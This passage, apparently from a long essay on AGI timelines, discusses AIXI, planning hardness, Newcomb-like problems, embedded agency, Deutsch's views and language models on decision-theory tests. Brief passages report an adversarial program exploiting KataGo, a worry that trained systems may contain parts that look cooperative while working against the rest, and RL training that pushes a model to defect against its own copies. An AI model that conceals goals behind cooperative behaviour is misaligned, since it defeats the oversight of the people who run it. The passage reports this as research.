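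This calculation estimates only when a blind search would succeed, so it doesn't show that AGI is thousands of years away. Hutter presented AIXI*tl* to show that a computable solution exists, and expected it to be directly usable only in toy environments.

### How hard it is to plan

A skeptic can make a better argument from results about planning in general. When an agent can always see the full state of its environment and knows the odds, finding the best plan is tractable. When an important fact is hidden, as in the tiger puzzle, the plan may have to depend on everything the agent has observed. If each step brings one of two observations, 100 steps can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different histories.

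Deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe such problems take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly.

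An AGI would constantly have to plan without knowing all the relevant facts, since it couldn't read a customer's mind or see inside a patient. If it had to find the best plan every time, faster computers would help very little, because each extra step in the plan could double the computation needed.

The undecidability result is less relevant to this argument because real projects end, and an agent that cares less about later rewards can ignore the very distant future and lose almost nothing. The PSPACE result applies to plans of realistic length, but it concerns exact answers to the hardest problems. The tiger puzzle has the same form as those problems, yet a short calculation solves it because the plan depends only on how many more sounds have come from one door than the other.

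### When a bad prior ruins the agent

Leike and Hutter challenged the optimistic argument in a different way in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Solomonoff's prior depends on which universal computer runs the programs, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. A poor choice of computer adds only a limited number of errors to prediction, but they showed that no such limit is guaranteed for AIXI.

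Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior that can make AIXI stick to almost any habit. Suppose the habit is staying in a chair. The prior gives about 95% probability to a world that looks normal while the agent stays seated but never rewards it again once it gets up. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, AIXI can expect at most about 0.05 from getting up. As long as it expects more than that from sitting, it stays in the chair. It never discovers its mistake, because sitting provides no evidence about what happens to an agent that gets up.

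Another of their priors makes every action seem equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. They also showed that judging agents by a suitably bad prior can place AIXI near the bottom of the scale and a simple program near the top. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal computer.

So the formula doesn't fully define the goal until someone chooses a sensible prior. This weakens the claim that only computation remains, but it doesn't show that choosing a prior will take long. Leike and Hutter note that more exploration reduces the problem. People who train AI systems can also use large amounts of data to make a system expect a world like ours, instead of choosing a universal computer in the abstract. AIXI's other flaws, such as treating its own machinery as separate from the world, raise different questions.

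### What Veness's agent could do

The most direct test of the theory is an agent built by Veness and colleagues, who published their final results in 2011. They replaced both computationally demanding parts of AIXI. The agent predicted the next bit of experience from recent bits, using a large family of simple models in place of all programs and giving more weight to the simpler ones. It used Monte Carlo tree search to sample possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of considering them all.

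Nobody told the agent the rules of the games, and it learned several of them almost perfectly on an ordinary workstation.

| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Tiger puzzle | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

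Search took much less computation than the worst case suggests. An exhaustive planner looking nine steps ahead in noughts and crosses would face more than 10⁴⁷ combinations of actions and observations, while the agent needed 2,500 samples per move. But it needed half a million steps of experience to master a game that a child can learn in an afternoon. Its models were too simple to represent the board as a grid or the fact that a line could run in several directions.

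Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and thought a variant of this agent might do it. Such a result was within reach, but it came from a different method. In 2015 DeepMind reported that its program DQN had learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, reaching more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. DQN used Bellman's equation to train a neural network that estimated the value of each action. It had no universal prior and did not search ahead. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days.

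### AlphaGo and MuZero

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, as Veness's agent had. David Silver, a coauthor of the Veness paper, led the project. AlphaGo took the idea of looking ahead and valuing positions from decision theory, and relied on data and computation for the rest. Its developers trained one network to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games, improved it through self-play, and trained another to estimate who would win. They gave the program the rules, so it didn't have to learn how the game worked.

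These networks greatly reduced the amount of search. AlphaZero, a successor trained without human games, learned which moves were worth examining. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and played far better than Deep Blue, which had examined 200 million.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, was closer to AIXI in design. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan. It matched AlphaZero at chess and Go and set new records on Atari games. But its model predicted only what mattered for choosing a move, such as the reward and the likely result, and it did not consider every possible explanation of its experience. For the board games, DeepMind used about 1,000 specialised chips just to generate practice games. This was practical because a computer can play Go against itself millions of times, whereas a company can't launch the same product millions of times to see what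 works.

### Language models and the theory

Reinforcement learning in current language models takes only its objective, a higher expected reward, from decision theory. The models' abilities come from training on text and on many problems with checkable answers.

Reasoning models make less use of explicit planning than AlphaGo did. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and reported that it did not scale well, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can. Reasoning models instead write out possible approaches and can abandon one that isn't working. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such training teaches a model to make decisions as decision theory describes.

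Genewein and colleagues see a closer connection to Solomonoff's method in the initial training on text. Giving likely tokens short codes turns a good predictor into a compression program. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 7.2 equally likely tokens, so it could store text in about 2.8 bits per token. Solomonoff's method favours short descriptions of data, so they interpret training on text as a limited approximation of that method that improves with scale. They think this somewhat supports the view that current methods can go a long way, but call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

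This interpretation came largely after the fact. The same report acknowledges that the theory behind AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI. The success of language models therefore doesn't count as a success for the plan of starting with AIXI and reducing the computation it needs.

### Whether hard problems mean long waits

Go shows that a worst-case result doesn't imply that computers will need centuries to beat people. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that, under one common set of rules and on boards of any size, working out who can force a win takes exponential time in the worst case. This is a stronger result than the one about planning with hidden facts, because it doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. Yet a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players 33 years later, in 2016.

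The theorem is still true, and nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board. Programs only had to play better than people, who can't solve it either. The programs are still far from perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. An amateur later used the same strategy to beat top programs. An approximation can be better than people overall and still fail badly in situations it has rarely encountered.

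The same reasoning applies to planning when some facts are hidden. A doctor who orders a blood test before choosing a treatment faces a larger version of the tiger puzzle. She considers a few likely illnesses, picks a useful test and thinks again when the result arrives, without calculating the best response to every possible sequence of results. As with the proofs about learning, an argument that machines can't plan well because that calculation is too hard would also apply to the doctor.

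A skeptic can reply, echoing Hutter's doubt, that people manage because evolution gave them good approximations, and that finding equally good ones for a machine may take a very long time. The concern is reasonable, but we can't infer from the theorems about planning how long that search will take. Training has already produced neural networks with good approximations for Go and for many tasks on computers. These networks do less well on long projects with delayed or ambiguous results, which is a better reason to expect slow progress than the PSPACE-completeness of planning.

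Worst-case hardness is more relevant to machines far beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues include it among the reasons even a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but add that approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

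## Whether decision theory's open problems must be solved first

Hutter's definition places AIXI outside the world it acts on, but any real machine would be part of its world. This is one of several gaps in the theory of rational choice. Some people argue from such gaps that AGI will have to wait:

1. An AGI has to make good decisions in the real world.
2. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of what makes a decision good for an agent in the real world.
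3. Engineers cannot build a thing before they have a theory of it.
4. AGI therefore has to wait for the theory.

The first two steps are mostly right. The argument depends on the third, which people rarely state and which is false of many inventions.

Benson-Tilsen makes a more careful version of the argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Shulman thinks AGI is unusually likely in the present period because developers are increasing its inputs so quickly. Benson-Tilsen replies that this follows only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and he thinks one of them, excellent philosophical work on the nature of intelligence, has grown only somewhat.

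### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
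|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, the player treats her own choice as evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. She should therefore take one box, as she should with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

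Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice can bring about. The million is either in the box or not, and she can't change that now. If the chance that it is there is *q*, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the theory implies that she should take both.

Under each theory, she should maximise expected utility, but the theories differ in which probabilities she should use. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still presents Nozick's two lines of reasoning as a puzzle, more than fifty years after he published them.

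*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third rule. An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A good predictor has in effect worked out the player's function in advance, so under this rule the player should take one box.

Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in a case called the smoking lesion. In this case, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. On a simple reading, evidential decision theory recommends against smoking, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. Functional and causal decision theory both recommend smoking if you enjoy it, since giving it up wouldn't remove the gene.

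Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that functional decision theory does better than both older theories in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is good at reading faces finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if the man is going to pay once they reach town. Once the man is in town, paying can't cause his rescue or give him new evidence of it, so an agent following either older theory would refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves such an agent in the desert. An agent following functional decision theory would pay, so the driver rescues it.

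Functional decision theory is incomplete. An agent using it has to consider what would happen if a function gave an output it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. Nobody has a general method for answering such questions.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to give that claim a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit ought to give it a probability of about 10%.

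*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a stock market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. A separate program slowly proves theorems, while imaginary traders buy and sell according to any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

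Many good properties follow from this one requirement:

- If nobody can find a quick way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents.
- If statements follow a pattern that a fast program can detect, the prices come to reflect it, often long before the theorem prover reaches those statements.
- The algorithm learns accurate probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, without falling into paradox.

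*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this result the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "ultimately impractical". Each day it considers more traders from an endless list, then searches by brute force for prices they can't exploit. Its guarantees describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and it has no way of choosing which questions deserve thought.

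For centuries, mathematicians have judged which conjectures are likely to be true without using this theory. The AI systems recently credited with proofs of open conjectures don't use it either.

### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares a video game player with a robot in the real world. The player sees the screen, presses buttons and can ignore his own brain, because it isn't in the game. The robot is part of its world. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, can alter its own machinery, and may meet copies of itself.

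Their main example is an agent that has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It knows its own program, and it searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that the $5 note would bring more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough it will always take the $5:

1. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose that a proof of it exists.
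2. The agent will find the proof and take the $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. The second half is also true, because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this.
5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever someone can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, the statement itself has a proof. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

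This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to define good decisions for an agent that can reason about itself. People don't face it, and they take the $10 without needing to know Löb's theorem. Language models don't face it either, because they don't choose by searching for proofs about their own output.

AIXI has a related problem with other agents. It considers only worlds that a program could generate, but no program can compute AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore does not consider any world containing a second AIXI, and that the usual guarantees about its performance do not apply in such a world.

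Researchers have made some progress on these problems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct fix, having the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Most people had assumed without proof that this would fail, but the paper reports both positive and negative results. Infra-Bayesian agents are meant to handle a world too big to model fully. They use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and plan for the worst distribution in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests such agents, and argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

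### What the researchers claim

A skeptic could apply Davidson's method to these problems and arrive at "centuries". Newcomb's problem has been open for 57 years, so Laplace's rule gives a median of another 58 years to a solution. If AGI required solutions to three separate problems of the same age, the median time to solve all three would be about 220 years. This calculation assumes that AGI needs the solutions and that the problems are independent. But Demski and Garrabrant describe theirs as parts of a single problem, so one insight might solve several.

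The people who work on decision theory's open problems mostly don't assume that these must be solved before artificial general intelligence can be built. Demski and Garrabrant complain that current methods amount to "finding a bunch of stuff that we don't understand" and checking whether it achieves the goal. They worry that these methods are especially likely to produce parts with goals of their own, which would look cooperative while working against the rest of the system, but they don't argue that the methods will fail to produce powerful systems. They also ask how an agent can build a more intelligent successor that won't use its intelligence against the agent, a problem that would need solving only if more intelligent machines were possible.

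Their forecasts, given earlier, support the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen, who coauthored the logical induction paper, and Demski both had median dates for artificial general intelligence within this century, although the problems they had worked on were still open.

### Deutsch's argument from philosophy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks AGI can't be built until theory advances. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He was sure AGI was possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including a brain. He thought researchers were failing because they had the wrong philosophy of knowledge.

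Deutsch's argument follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Popper rejected the common view that knowledge comes from induction, which means extending observed regularities to new cases. Deutsch says that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from other animals and from existing programs. He concludes that anyone trying to build an AGI by turning experiences and rewards into ideas is working on the wrong problem.

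This argument doesn't give a date for AGI. Deutsch inferred from the small genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees that the missing knowledge can't be very complicated, and he found it plausible that "just a single idea" was needed. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarises a talk in which he called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent. *AGI Isn't Close*, an essay by one of his followers, dismisses any probability of AGI by a given date as "prophecy", because nobody can foresee what people will discover. If that is right, the objection applies to a forecast of 2300 as much as to one of 2030.

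Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, added that Bayesian updating can at best choose among existing guesses, not produce new ones. Solomonoff's method seems to be a counterexample because it starts with every possible program, including explanations nobody has thought of, but no computer can search them all. Deutsch could reply that creativity is whatever lets people find good explanations without an exhaustive search, and that Solomonoff's formula doesn't explain how they do it.

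He also concluded that researchers would have to stop setting testable objectives and training programs to meet them. Researchers have kept working this way. AlexNet appeared in the same year as his first essay, and developers have since trained language models to predict text and then to solve problems with checkable answers. At the time, a reader of *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that neural networks and other probabilistic models were real progress. The objection looks much stronger now that systems trained this way write software and prove theorems.

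Popper's view might still explain part of their success, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems looks more like guessing and eliminating errors than like induction from past text. The first models trained this way appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

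Deutsch's followers have two replies. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* holds that language models remix their training text and don't originate explanations. The recent proofs make this hard to maintain in general, because a proof of an open conjecture wasn't in the training text. *AGI Isn't Close* argues more persuasively that people set the problem and the rules for the game-playing program AlphaZero, which only searched for good solutions. The same is true when a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have already stated.

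Deutsch thinks a real AGI would choose its own problems. Midway through a chess game, it could decide to play for the most interesting position instead of a win, or refuse to play. He may be right that nobody will build such a system by training it towards a fixed goal. But his standard is higher than the usual one, under which a machine could count as an AGI even if it only ever worked on the tasks it was given.

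### Steam engines and nuclear weapons

Some inventions came before their theory, and others depended on it. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. In 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be, and physicists formulated the main laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Newcomen's engine did, however, use atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated in the 1640s and 1650s.

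Physicists worked out the basic theory of nuclear weapons before anyone built one. Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei could split, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945.

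These cases differ in whether a design that is only partly right still works. Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all its fuel but still pumped water, so engineers could improve it by trial and error. A piece of uranium too small for a chain reaction doesn't produce a small explosion, and without a calculation showing that the bomb could work, no government would have paid for the enormous plants needed to separate the uranium.

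In this respect, AI is much more like the steam engine. A mediocre language model is still useful, and its developers can measure whether a change has improved it. They have some theory to draw on, such as probability and the mathematics of adjusting a network's settings, much as Newcomen had the science of air pressure. But they have made rapid progress without a theory of intelligence.

A skeptic could reply that language models may be improving towards something other than AGI, just as no amount of work on steam engines would have produced a nuclear reactor. That would be a good reply if the missing ability gave no partial results until someone understood it completely. But most of the abilities critics say are missing, such as planning and reliability, come in degrees.

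Even the nuclear case gives little support to the claim that AGI is centuries away. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called getting power from atoms "moonshine". The first bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. If AGI depends on an undiscovered theory, experts may not anticipate it.

The comparison with steam also fits the concern about safety. Engineers built high-pressure boilers before they understood them well, and many exploded.

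### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

People can reason well about decisions without a settled decision theory, so an agent doesn't need one to do so. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 forum post, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which the most popular answer to Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes, got only about 39%. Researchers have now tested whether language models can also reason about such cases.

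Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of test questions on decision theory in 2024. According to the same post, they found that models that did better on these questions, and on general benchmarks, were more likely to favour taking one box. The current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 that ask which theory's advice a model prefers, according to Epoch AI. Most of the questions are original, and random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right.

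So a model can work out almost perfectly what follows in these situations, although nobody has settled which decision theory is correct. This doesn't mean that models are ready to settle it. Cooper and colleagues also asked models to rate philosophical arguments, and compared the ratings with experts' ratings. The best models scored well below the highest score the researchers thought possible, though the researchers loosely estimate that models will start to approach it in about a year.

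*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that seven models from different companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem. It then reduces the $1 million prize to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to both boxes, but Grok got roughly the same figures and still took one. This was an informal test with few repetitions, but it suggests that a model's choice doesn't always follow from its calculation.

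Training can change these preferences without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, played a game against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each version of the game, scored each run by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the runs that scored above the average of the 16.

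Suppose 12 runs cooperate and 4 defect. Each cooperating run meets 11 others that cooperate and 4 that defect, and averages about 0.47 points. Each defecting run meets 12 that cooperate and 3 that defect, and averages 1.6. Training therefore favours defection, even though every run would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct, including in abstract discussions unrelated to the game. The researchers chose an artificial setup to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the model acquired a decision theory without anyone having to define the right one. Developers can build capable agents this way while the theory remains unsettled, and may find out only afterwards how those agents treat copies of themselves.
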